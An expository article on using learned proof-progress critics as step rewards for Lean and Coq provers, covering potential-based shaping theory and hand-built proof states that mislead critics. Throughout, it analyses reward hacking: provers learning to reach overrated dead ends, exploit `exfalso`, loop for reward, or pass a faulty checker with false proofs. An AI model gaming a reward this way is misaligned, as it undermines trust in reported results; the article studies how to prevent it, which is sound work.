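# Learned proof-progress critics as step rewards in formal theorem proving

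## Proof states, progress critics and step rewards

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check in full. Lean and Coq (since renamed Rocq) are widely used examples. In automated theorem proving, a machine, today usually a language model, writes the proof in such a system. A proof-progress critic is a learned model that estimates how likely an unfinished proof is to be completed, or how many steps are missing. The estimate can help a prover decide which unfinished proof to work on next. It can also serve as a reward during training, given after each step that seems to bring the proof closer to its end. However, a prover trained to raise the critic's score may learn to reach unfinished proofs that the critic scores too highly, and these need not be any closer to completion.

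### One proof, tactic by tactic

A user of Lean or Coq builds a proof by issuing commands called tactics. After each tactic, the proof assistant displays the tactic state, which is the list of open goals. Each goal consists of a statement to prove and the hypotheses available for proving it.

The theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n is the running example of Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *QEDCartographer*, which describes a prover for Coq. The theorem looks too obvious to need a proof, but Coq defines addition by recursion on the first number: 0 + m is m, and S n + m is S (n + m), where S n means the successor of n. So 0 + n = n holds by mere computation, while n + 0 = n takes an induction. (Lean recurses on the second number, and there the two statements swap roles.)

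| Tactic | Tactic state afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | One goal: for all n, n + 0 = n |
| `induction n` | Two goals: 0 + 0 = 0; and S n + 0 = S n, with the hypothesis n + 0 = n |
| `reflexivity` | One goal: S n + 0 = S n, with the hypothesis n + 0 = n |
| `simpl` | One goal: S (n + 0) = S n, with the hypothesis n + 0 = n |
| `congruence` | No goals |

The tactic `reflexivity` closes the base case because both sides compute to 0. In the inductive step, `simpl` applies the definition of addition once, and `congruence` uses the induction hypothesis to replace n + 0 by n inside the successor. When no goals are left, the user types `Qed`, and a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

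The example contains both kinds of branching found in proof search. A goal needs only one working tactic, but a tactic works only if the prover can prove every goal it creates, here the base case and the induction step. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) represents this as an AND/OR graph. A goal is an OR node, solved when any of its children is solved. A decomposition of a goal into subgoals is an AND node, solved when all of its children are, and one with no subgoals counts as solved at once. When the edges carry costs, a goal takes its lowest-cost decomposition, and a decomposition adds up the costs of its subgoals. A false goal has infinite cost, so any decomposition that contains one does too, however easy the other subgoals are. A critic can therefore judge nine out of ten goals correctly and still be wrong about whether the state can be proved, if the goal it misjudges is the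 false one.

Goals can depend on one another. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where the number ?m is not yet chosen. Setting ?m to 7 makes the first goal easy and the second unprovable. Their Lean prover keeps such goals together in one node until a tactic fixes the shared value.

### Proving as a decision process

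Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding the results. In theorem proving, researchers treat the tactic state as the state and the tactic, a string of text, as the action. The proof assistant carries out the transition by running the tactic. Transitions are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the prover policy, the model that proposes the next tactic. The simplest reward is the outcome reward, which is 1 when the proof assistant accepts a complete proof and 0 otherwise. With this reward and no discounting, the value of a state is the probability that the current policy will finish the proof from there. This value depends on the policy as well as the state, so a provable goal can have a value near 0 if the policy is weak.

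Real systems vary this scheme. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, which favours short proofs. When a state splits into independent goals, its return is the minimum of their returns, so only the longest branch counts. This encourages splitting a goal into parts of equal difficulty. NanoProof likewise receives minus the depth of the proof tree, whereas QEDCartographer's estimates add up the steps needed for all the goals. A fixed penalty per tactic does not measure progress, because it is the same for useful and useless tactics.

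This makes the reward sparse. If a policy picks a useful tactic half the time, it will complete a proof that needs twenty useful tactics in a row about once in a million attempts. The other attempts all earn zero, whether they went wrong at the second tactic or the last. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues point out that an agent that starts this way gets no rewards and never updates its policy.

Error messages are of limited help in judging progress. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that a tactic that Lean runs without error is a sound step but may not help close the proof. In the example above, `symmetry` would legally turn n + 0 = n into n = n + 0. Such moves are not rare. In a representative run of NanoProof, 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path from the theorem, and the search discarded them.

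The usual way around the problem is expert iteration. The policy first learns to imitate human proofs, then searches for proofs of many theorems. The system trains it on the states and tactics from the proofs that the proof assistant accepts, which produces a somewhat better policy for the next round. NanoProof starts with about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library, then moves on to 96,967 statements that a model had translated into Lean. The policy learns nothing from a failed search, so Kripner and Straka spend less effort on theorems that the prover has never proved. They also spend less on those it proves reliably, which concentrates training on theorems it proves only some of the time. Step rewards are meant to provide a training signal from failed searches as well.

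### The critic and its two uses

C(s) is the critic's score for state s, where 1 is best. Some critics estimate the chance of completing the proof, and others estimate the number of steps remaining, which can be converted into a score. QEDCartographer sets C = γ^d for a goal that needs d more steps. With γ = 0.9, a goal one step from its proof scores 0.9 and a goal five steps away scores 0.59. A state that contains both goals gets the product of their scores, 0.53, which corresponds to six steps. Critics in different systems learn from different labels, so their scores have different meanings.

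In proof search, the critic's scores determine which state is explored next. Best-first search keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, takes the one with the best score, and asks the policy for several tactics. It runs each tactic in the proof assistant, drops those that fail, and scores the resulting states before adding them to the list. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) calls this pattern "score-then-expand" and finds it in most earlier proof-search systems. Without a critic, the score can be the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the tactics that led to the state.

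The n + 0 = n example shows both how a critic can help a search and how it can err. The tactic predictor gives 52% to `intros`, which merely names the variable, and 21% to `induction n`. After `intros` it never proposes induction, because that sequence is very rare in its training data. Proverbot9001, an earlier prover that searches depth-first by these probabilities, therefore follows the `intros` branch until it runs out of time (the illustration uses a shortened limit). QEDCartographer's critic also ranks `intros` first initially. It estimates a total proof length of 4.0 steps through `intros` and 6.0 through `induction n`, counting the step already taken. But its estimates for the three states that follow `intros` are 7.2, 6.1 and 7.6. These are all higher than 6.0, so the search switches to the induction branch, which is still in the queue, and finds the proof.

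The goal after `intros` is provable, but this prover does not find a way to continue from it, so the state counts as a dead end for training. The critic scored the state too high, and the search wasted one expansion on it.

The other use pays the score to the policy. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the reward of a language-model agent in a general form: a task reward on completion, an optional reward for progress at a single step, and zero otherwise. With a critic as the judge of progress, the reward for a tactic that leads from state s to state s′ might be

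reward = outcome + β · C(s′), or reward = outcome + β · (C(s′) − C(s)),

where β sets how much the critic counts. Such an extra payment is a shaping reward. In the second version the critic's score acts as a potential, a number attached to each state whose change the policy collects, and a theorem gives conditions under which payments of that form leave the best policy unchanged.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues do not reward their tactic predictor this way, but their scores can be used to work out what each formula would do at the first step. The state after `intros` scores 0.73, for three steps remaining, and the state after `induction n` scores 0.59, for five. Either formula would therefore give the larger reward to `intros`, which leads to the dead end. Under the second formula, the policy would lose part of that reward on the next step, because even the best of the following states scores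 only 0.65, while under the first it would keep all of it.

A search that follows a bad score still has its other states in the queue, and the policy is the same afterwards as before. Training on the bad score changes the policy itself, which then proposes similar tactics on other theorems and visits more states of the kind that the critic misjudges. (A misled search can affect training too when it supplies the proofs for expert iteration, but only through which correct proofs it happens to find.)

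A state is overrated when the critic scores it well above its true chance of being proved. Such a state may contain a goal that cannot be proved from its hypotheses, or it may be a dead end only for the current prover. The central question about using progress critics as rewards is whether a prover trained on the scores learns to reach overrated states instead of states nearer a real proof. For this to happen, the critic must overrate some states that the policy can reach, and the reward for reaching them must outweigh whatever the policy loses in completed proofs. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues describe this failure for a hand-written reward. An agent rewarded for making goals simpler might learn to run only `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces any goal with the statement False. False is as simple as a goal can get, but it is provable only if the hypotheses contradict each other. Whether learned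 critics can be exploited in this way is an empirical question.

### What the final check guarantees

None of this lets a false theorem through, because the kernel checks the finished proof without using the critic's score. It rejects a proof with open goals even if the critic scored that state at 0.99. Lean's placeholder `sorry` lets an unfinished file compile with a warning, so serious evaluations exclude it explicitly. Jain and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the assembled file compiles with Lean's standard axioms alone and without `sorry` or its equivalents. The validator used in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) also compares the proof with the original statement and rejects added assumptions. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a program for judging submitted Lean proofs, can also run a second, separately written kernel. An exploited critic therefore wastes training effort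 and leaves a prover that finishes fewer proofs than it otherwise would.

The guarantee depends on running the full check. Kripner and Straka used a tool that executes Lean one tactic at a time, and an older version of it did not pass each step to the kernel. Their prover found 12 incorrect proofs of problems in the validation half of MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and the tool accepted all of them. They print one of these proofs, and Lean rejects it when compiling it as an ordinary file. The fault lay in the source of the outcome reward, not in a learned critic, and a policy trained on that tool's results would have been learning to write false proofs.

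Kernels can have bugs too, though rarely. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited an error in Lean's kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as excerpted in skybrian-links.

A more ordinary limit is that the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. The same post reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Such mismatches affect what a reader may conclude about the mathematics, but not whether the prover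 proved the statement it was given.

### Which provers work this way

A critic that scores tactic states is useful only to a prover that has access to them. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into tree-search methods, which build a proof line by line, and methods that write the whole proof before compiling it. AlphaProof is the best-known step-level prover. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry system's solution brought the combined score to silver-medal level. Other step-level provers include NanoProof and the BFS-Prover series. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, as combining tree search with informal reasoning.

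Whole-proof systems now lead the benchmarks, mostly as agents that write a proof, read the compiler's error messages and revise. Moalla and colleagues ran the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 in a simple loop of this kind, without imposing a search structure, and it solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. AlphaProof's best published result is 56.1% on a held-out part of that collection. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large general models at equal compute.

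Some systems combine the two approaches. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which language-model agents write proof sketches with gaps and can call AlphaProof to fill a single gap. In LEVER, an agent breaks the theorem into lemmas, and a language model reads each open lemma and estimates how much work is left to prove it. The model acts as a progress critic at the level of lemmas instead of tactics, and it can overrate a false lemma just as a tactic-level critic can overrate a proof state.

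## What reward-shaping theory guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

A prover can collect the critic's score itself after each tactic, or only the change in the score. The change is the safer payment, for a reason that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved for decision problems in general. They asked which extra rewards leave the best policy as it was, and found that a payment of this form always does:

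F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the potential, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for every step it lies in the future. The theorem does not require Φ to be accurate, so Φ can be a trained critic, a count of open goals or a table of random numbers. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the problem, any other extra reward may change the best policy, unless it only rescales the original reward.

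*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

### Why the payments cancel

Take an episode that runs through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The prover gains the potential of each state in between on arrival and loses it again on departure, with the same discount both times. Only the two ends survive in the sum:

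total shaping reward = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on what the prover does, because the theorem fixes the starting state. In a problem that never ends, the other term goes to zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. But proof attempts do end, and the state they end in depends on the tactics.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the end term can make an agent prefer a worse outcome. In one example, an agent chooses between two final states, one with a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, shaping makes the agent prefer the state with no real reward. An earlier fix, giving no shaping reward on the last transition, only moves the problem back one step, since the states just before the end can have equally misleading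 potentials. Counting the potential as zero wherever an episode stops, for whatever reason, does fix the problem. A state where one episode stops keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

Every episode then receives exactly −Φ(s₀) in shaping reward. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. The guarantee also covers a small model that cannot represent the best policy, because the best policy it can represent stays the same.

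### One overrated state

Suppose the critic scores a theorem's starting state at 0.3. One tactic leads to a dead end that the critic scores at 0.8, and the prover can then use harmless moves such as `symmetry` to stay among states with that score until the attempt stops after 20 steps. The totals below assume γ = 1, full weight on the critic (β = 1) and an outcome reward of 1.

| Payment after each tactic | 20 steps, all in the dead end | Proof finished in 5 steps |
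|---|---|---|
| Raw score | about 16 | at most 6 |
| Score difference, last score kept | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Score difference, last score set to zero | −0.3 | +0.7 |

When the raw score is used as the step reward, the prover gets far more reward from the dead end than from the real proof. It receives 0.8 twenty times in the dead end, whereas finishing a proof stops the rewards. The dead end would still give more reward even if the critic gave every state of the real proof a perfect score.

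With score differences, the prover earns 0.5 for entering the dead end and nothing for staying. If the training code keeps the last score when time runs out, the total is also 0.5. A finished proof earns a total of 1.7, but the prover is rarely certain to finish one. Suppose a genuine attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a state scored at 0.1, for a total of −0.2. The attempt then has a higher expected reward than the dead end only if p exceeds about 0.37. On harder theorems, where p is lower than this, the prover earns more on average by entering the dead end. A partial fix, setting the score to zero for finished proofs but not for attempts that run out of time, lowers the total for success to 0.7 and raises the threshold to about 0.78.

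Setting the score to zero whenever an attempt ends subtracts 0.8 at the last step in the dead end, which brings the total to −0.3. Every failed attempt now gets −0.3 and every successful one gets 0.7, so any chance of a proof is better than the dead end. The critic's error remains, but it no longer affects which policy is best.

### Time limits

A 20-step limit may be part of the task or only a convenience of training. In the second case, the agent should learn to act indefinitely, and the limit serves to restart it often. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat such a cut-off as a real ending. The remedy is to bootstrap, which means adding the learner's own estimate of the reward that would have followed the last state.

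If the prover will face the same step limit in use, reaching the limit is a true ending and the final potential should be zero. If the limit is only a convenience, bootstrapping can also preserve the guarantee, but the estimate of future reward has to include the shaping rewards. In the example, when a prover is cut off in the dead end, the dead end's potential of 0.8 has yet to be subtracted, so the correct estimate is −0.8 and the total is again −0.3. A newly initialised value model will output an estimate near zero, which makes the total +0.5 until training corrects this. The total is also +0.5 if the value model shares the critic's error and puts the dead end's chance of success at 0.8, because that expected reward cancels the −0.8.

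### A critic that changes during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but systems often retrain their critics as the prover improves. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the proof to potentials that change over time, provided that each state's potential is evaluated when the agent visits it. The shaping reward for a step from s at time t to s′ at time t′ is then γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), and the terms cancel as they do with a fixed potential. The potential does not have to converge, which Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials that never stabilise.

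The condition is easy to break in code because many learners store old transitions and reuse them for training. Suppose a retrained critic scores every state 0.2 higher than the old one did, and the program recomputes the score of the state reached but keeps the stored score of the state left. In a 20-step attempt with a final potential of zero, each of the first 19 transitions then receives 0.2 too much reward. This adds 3.8 even if the attempt makes no progress, and longer attempts gain more. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from recomputing both scores with the current critic, which restores the cancellation for the moment but changes the reward function every time the critic is updated. Storing both original scores also keeps the rewards correct, but a batch of stored transitions then mixes rewards from many versions of the critic. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which compromise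 works best.

For this reason, published claims of invariance can be hard to check. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, improve a potential throughout training and cite the 2012 result as their guarantee. Bahrpeyma could not confirm the claim because they do not make clear how they recompute the rewards of stored transitions. Provers that train only on fresh attempts avoid this problem. If the critic also stays frozen while the prover collects and uses a batch, the original theorem applies to that batch without extension.

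Some critics score a tactic together with the state in which the prover would use it. The cancellation then leaves a term that differs from tactic to tactic, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian et al., 2020) explains that the agent has to correct for this term when choosing an action. A prover that picks the tactic with the highest learned value, without this correction, can therefore end up with a different policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes et al., 2025) describes a 2015 method that was meant to convert any reward into a potential of this kind without changing the best policy, and reports that later work showed the conversion can change it.

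### Training that never sees the later loss

The cancellation happens in the sum over an episode, so the guarantee is useful only to a training method that takes that sum into account in some way.

If a method credits each tactic with only its immediate reward, the tactic that enters the dead end receives +0.5. Whichever tactic the prover runs at step 20 receives −0.8, even though it had nothing to do with the decision to enter the dead end. Training therefore makes entering the dead end more likely, and the policy learns to raise the critic's score as quickly as possible.

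Devlin and Kudenko stress that the γ in the shaping reward must be the learner's own discount factor. A learner that ignores everything after the current step has γ = 0, so the theorem permits only a shaping reward of −Φ(s). That reward is the same for every tactic available in s, so it can't help the learner choose between them. If score differences do guide such a learner, they violate the theorem's condition.

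Updating one step at a time still assigns the right credit if the learner has an accurate value model for the shaped rewards. Suppose the true chance of a proof from the start is 0.4. The model's value is then 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for the start and −0.8 for the dead end. Entering the dead end gets a credit of 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.4, which is the chance of success the prover gave up. The critic's scores cancel, as they would for any critic, however bad, as long as the value model is accurate.

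Language models are often trained without a value model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* gives each tactic its own reward and computes no returns, because credit based on returns made training unstable in its experiments. It also interprets its method as a discrete approximation of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the chance of completing the partial proof. This may help explain why the rewards are useful, but the invariance theorem does not apply, because rewards for later tactics are never credited to the earlier tactics that led to them. The tactic rewards in that system come from Lean's error reports and the outcome, so there is no learned score for the policy to maximize, as there would be if a learned critic supplied the rewards.

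### The same optimum, but a learner that may not find it

A proof about the best policy doesn't establish what a particular learner will do with a limited number of attempts. A Q-value is a learner's estimate of the total future reward after a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with a fixed shaping potential makes the same updates as one without shaping whose Q-values start out equal to that potential. A good critic therefore gives the learner good initial estimates. If the critic overrates a state, the learner starts with too high an estimate there, and has to visit the state and receive less reward than estimated before the estimate comes down.

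In a small maze, that takes a few visits. A prover almost never sees the same tactic state twice across different theorems, so it depends on its network to apply the lowered value estimate to similar states. The equivalence also holds only for learners that keep a separate value for every state and choose actions by relative value. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it fails when the critic changes, because a changing critic keeps influencing exploration long after the initial values would have faded.

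Adding a constant to the potential should make no difference in a continuing problem, since it shifts every policy's return equally. But according to Bahrpeyma, the experiments in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that such a shift measurably changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning. Bahrpeyma recommends reporting separately whether the objective is unchanged, whether training is stable, and whether the source of the extra reward stays accurate on the states the policy visits as it changes. Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the objective is unchanged.

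The safe version also loses some of the critic's help. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that with final potentials of zero, all finite episodes that miss the goal get the same return, which is −0.3 in the example. A method that compares whole attempts by their total reward will therefore learn nothing from a batch of failures, however good the critic is. The paper instead keeps nonzero potentials at the end to speed up learning, accepting that this may change the best policy.

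Crediting each tactic with all the rewards that follow it does not get around this. For a tactic used in state s, those rewards add up to the outcome minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on which tactic the prover chose, it works as a baseline, a number that training subtracts to reduce noise. An accurate critic therefore makes training steadier and a bad one makes it noisier, but neither pulls the policy towards high-scoring states. The critic can steer the policy only while the learner's value estimates have not yet converged, or when the rewards break the theorem's conditions and so lose its guarantee.

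Theory gives some reason to expect shaping to speed up learning. Bahrpeyma cites Laud and DeJong (2003), who studied the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When shaping makes that number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the whole problem. This result would help a prover only if the critic were informative in that region, which the invariance theorem does not guarantee.

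### The best-looking of several candidates

Even a critic that is right on average makes errors, and choosing the state with the highest score favours overestimates. Suppose eight tactics lead to eight states with the same true chance of being proved, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The highest of the eight scores is too high by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 100 would be too high by about 2.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a true chance of 0.4, the highest of eight scores would average about 0.54. The effect shrinks if the true chances differ by much more than the noise, because the state with the best true chance then usually scores highest despite the errors.

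This selection error affects both search and training. In a search, it usually wastes one expansion, as with `intros` in the n + 0 = n example. If the critic also overrates everything that follows, the search may spend its whole budget in that region.

Training passes the critic's error on to the policy. Errors without any pattern do limited harm, because a policy cannot learn to predict them on new theorems, and updates in random directions partly cancel. Errors that many states share are more harmful. If a critic tends to overrate states with short goals, for example, a policy can learn to produce short goals everywhere, even with tactics that make them unprovable. After some updates, the eight candidates at each step are already overrated, and the critic picks the most overrated of them. Whether a policy will find Lean goals that mislead a critic in this way is a separate question from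 how easily one can build them.

Ranking also works with less accurate scores, because only their order matters. Adding 0.2 to every score leaves the order of the search queue unchanged, but it adds a bonus for every extra step when the raw scores are used as rewards. Good search results are therefore weak evidence that the same scores would make a good reward.

### A statistical guarantee and the states it covers

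Potential-based shaping preserves the objective even when the critic is bad. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) gives a bound, for a simple case, that addresses how good a critic must be for a prover to rely on it outright. The paper defines statistical provability as the probability that a given prover reaches a verified proof within B calls to the proof assistant, averaged over the theorems it receives.

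Their prover learns from a fixed set of data and then stops learning. For each number of calls remaining, a model estimates how likely each tactic is to leave a state from which the best possible prover could still finish. At test time, the prover runs the tactic with the highest estimate and never backtracks. If every estimate lies within ε of the truth, the chosen tactic is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the best may score ε too low and the chosen one ε too high. Adding up these losses along the attempt gives

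loss in success probability ≤ 2ε × L

where L is the average number of calls the learned prover makes before it finishes or runs out of budget. Shorter proofs help because they leave fewer occasions for a wrong choice.

The error ε comes from the limits of the model, gaps in the training data and noise in the labels. The part not due to the model's limits falls roughly as n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of labels and d is the effective dimension of the relevant proof states. With d = 10, halving that part takes about 4,000 times as many labels. A representation that places similar proof states close together can lower d, and Sonoda and colleagues give this as one reason retrieval and better encodings work in practice.

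The bound depends on the error limit holding for every estimate. In a deterministic proof assistant, the best possible prover either can or cannot finish from a given state within the budget, so the true values in this theory are all 0 or 1. If every estimate's error were below one half, the estimates would separate good tactics from bad ones perfectly, and the greedy prover would lose nothing. A single dead end scored 0.8 exceeds that limit. The theory therefore covers only critics that don't seriously overrate any state in the relevant region, because the bound is too loose to be useful for the rest.

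The labels are also idealised, because they should show whether the best possible continuation succeeds, but real data come from the prover being used. If that prover never completes a proof from a provable state, the state gets a label of 0. Sonoda and colleagues include the resulting bias in ε.

The region where the estimates must be accurate matters most for training. It must contain the data and every comparison the learned prover makes in use, and the data must cover all of it with some minimum density. The candidates at each state the prover reaches must include at least one best tactic. Sonoda and colleagues suggest estimating the region from recorded proof attempts, and they state that the bound no longer applies to a new prover that leaves that region.

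When the policy is frozen, a search has a fair chance of staying among states where the critic is accurate. The critic changes which candidates the search follows up, but the same policy still proposes them, and they tend to resemble those in its earlier attempts. (The theorem covers only greedy proving, and search with backtracking requires further assumptions.) Training the policy on the critic's score changes the proposals. It moves the policy towards states with high estimates, which may be too high where the data are thin. Accuracy measured on the old policy's attempts is then a poor guide to accuracy on the new policy's, so the critic needs new labels from the states the new policy reaches.

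## Constructed goals that look easier than they are

A single ordinary tactic can turn a provable Lean goal into an unprovable one that looks easier. A progress critic scores a tactic state from its text. Few open goals, short statements, conclusions that match well-known lemmas, and arithmetic without variables often appear when a proof is nearly finished. A critic that relies on one of these features will overrate an unprovable state that has it.

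Anyone can write down by hand proof states that look easier than they are. This shows only that such states exist and that a prover could reach them, and is not evidence that a given critic scores them too highly or that any prover has learned to steer proofs toward them.

The examples follow Lean's display, with hypotheses before the sign ⊢ and the statement to prove after it. A goal is unprovable if some values make all its hypotheses true and its statement false, because a proof would have to cover those values too. All variables in the table can be read as integers.

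| Tactic | Before | After | Why the result has no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exfalso` | a ≤ b ⊢ a ≤ b + 1 | a ≤ b ⊢ False | a = b = 0 satisfies the hypothesis |
| `left` | ⊢ x < 0 ∨ 0 ≤ x | ⊢ x < 0 | fails for x = 0 |
| `clear h` | h : 0 < x ⊢ 0 < x + 1 | ⊢ 0 < x + 1 | fails for x = −1 |
| `generalize 3 = x` | ⊢ 2 + 3 = 5 | ⊢ 2 + x = 5 | fails for x = 0 |
| `apply mul_nonneg` | a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 ⊢ 0 ≤ a · b | two goals with the same hypotheses: ⊢ 0 ≤ a and ⊢ 0 ≤ b | both fail for a = b = −1 |
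| `exists 3` | ⊢ ∃ n, n · n = 16 | ⊢ 3 · 3 = 16 | 9 is not 16 |

Lean runs all six tactics without an error.

### Short statements

The `exfalso` tactic replaces the goal with `False`, the shortest possible goal, which can be proved only from contradictory hypotheses. In the table the hypotheses are consistent, so `False` is unprovable, whereas a single library lemma would have proved the original goal.

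A critic shouldn't give every `False` goal a low score, because some are easy to prove. If the hypotheses include both p and ¬p, the tactic `contradiction` closes the goal in one step. According to the Lean reference manual, automatic tactics such as `apply_assumption` also try `exfalso` when a direct attempt fails. Every `False` goal in a finished proof has contradictory hypotheses, since otherwise it couldn't have been proved. A critic trained only on finished proofs could therefore give every `False` goal a high score and be right on all its training examples.

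Applying `left` to the goal x < 0 ∨ 0 ≤ x, for an arbitrary integer x, leaves x < 0 to prove. The new goal is less than half as long and is part of a true statement, but it is false for x = 0. `right` fails too, because 0 ≤ x is false for x = −1. Which half holds depends on the integer, so the proof has to split into cases before it picks a side. The split doubles the number of goals. `left` is then the correct tactic in the case where x < 0 is a hypothesis, so a critic has to take that hypothesis into account to tell the correct use from the mistake.

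### Missing hypotheses

Deleting a hypothesis with `clear` shortens the state without changing the statement. Users do this to tidy up, and it is harmless unless the proof needs the hypothesis, as it does in the example.

The `generalize` example comes from the official Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, where it serves as a warning to users. The tactic replaces the number 3 by an arbitrary x, and a goal that `rfl` would have closed at once becomes unprovable. The textbook also gives the safe version, `generalize h : 3 = x`, which records the replacement as a hypothesis. The two results are

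- x : Nat ⊢ 2 + x = 5
- x : Nat, h : 3 = x ⊢ 2 + x = 5

The statements are identical, but only the version with h has a proof, which replaces x with 3. A critic that gives much more weight to the statement than to the hypotheses would score the two about equally. In a real proof with perhaps twenty hypotheses, the missing one would be much harder to spot. Pairs like this would be an easy way to test a critic, because any difference between the two scores must come from the hypothesis.

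### Familiar forms

The lemma `mul_nonneg` proves that a product is non-negative if both factors are. Its conclusion matches the goal 0 ≤ a · b, so Lean accepts `apply mul_nonneg` and leaves the goals 0 ≤ a and 0 ≤ b. These are among the most common side conditions in proofs about inequalities, and one hypothesis or one automatic tactic usually proves them. Here, however, the hypotheses are a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0. The product is still non-negative, but the library has a separate lemma for this case.

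`apply` checks only that a lemma's conclusion matches the goal, not whether its premises are true. According to the manual, the tactic returns one new goal for each premise that Lean could not fill in by itself. A policy that has seen `mul_nonneg` succeed many times on goals of this shape will probably propose it here, and a critic trained on the same proofs may well make the same mistake and approve it.

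### Arithmetic without variables

After `exists 3`, the goal is just the calculation 3 · 3 = 16. In finished proofs, goals like this are nearly always true and a single automatic tactic closes them, so this one resembles a state one step from the end. It differs from the provable 4 · 4 = 16 only in the digit used. Larger numbers make true and false goals harder to tell apart. For example, 37 · 37 = 1369 is true and 43 · 43 = 1369 is false, although both products end in 9. A critic would have to do the multiplication, or something equivalent, to score both correctly.

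In this case, the tactic `exists` provides a hint, because it inserts the proposed number and then tries a few simple ways to finish the proof. It completes the proof with 4, but with 3 it leaves the goal open without raising an error. A small calculation left open by `exists` is therefore more likely to be false than one left open by a tactic that doesn't try to finish the proof.

This is also the easiest of the six errors to detect by machine. The tactic `decide` evaluates a closed statement and reports if it is false. It does not accept statements with free variables, so it can't refute 0 ≤ a, and disproving such goals takes more work.

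### Goals that drop out of view

Fewer open goals usually means less left to prove, but a prover can lower the displayed number without proving anything. Most Lean tactics act on the main goal, the first in the list. To work on one goal at a time, a user can open a block for it with a bullet or the keyword `case`, and Lean hides the other goals until the block ends.

In the earlier attempt to prove 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, using 7 as the middle number leaves the goals 2 ≤ 7 and 7 ≤ 5. If the prover opens a block for 2 ≤ 7, the display shows only that goal and hides the false one, 7 ≤ 5. After `decide` proves 2 ≤ 7, no goals are left inside the block, so a critic that reads only this display can't distinguish the state from a finished proof.

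The error lasts only until the end of the block, when 7 ≤ 5 reappears, but by then the prover has already received a reward based on the display. Whether a prover can exploit this depends on its interface to Lean. A system that passes all goals to the critic, including hidden ones, does not have the problem.

### A loop that closes goals forever

Transitivity can also lead back to where it started. Suppose the goal is a ≤ b for two natural numbers.

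| Tactic | Open goals afterwards | Pay for closed goals only | Pay for closed, charge for opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a ≤ b | | |
| `apply le_trans` | a ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ b | 0 | −1 |
| `exact le_refl _` | a ≤ b | +1 | +1 |

The lemma `le_refl` states that every number is at most itself. Using it on a ≤ ?m forces ?m to be a, which closes that goal and turns the other one back into a ≤ b. (Lean also lists the unknown number ?m as a goal of its own, which disappears as soon as ?m has a value. The table leaves it out.)

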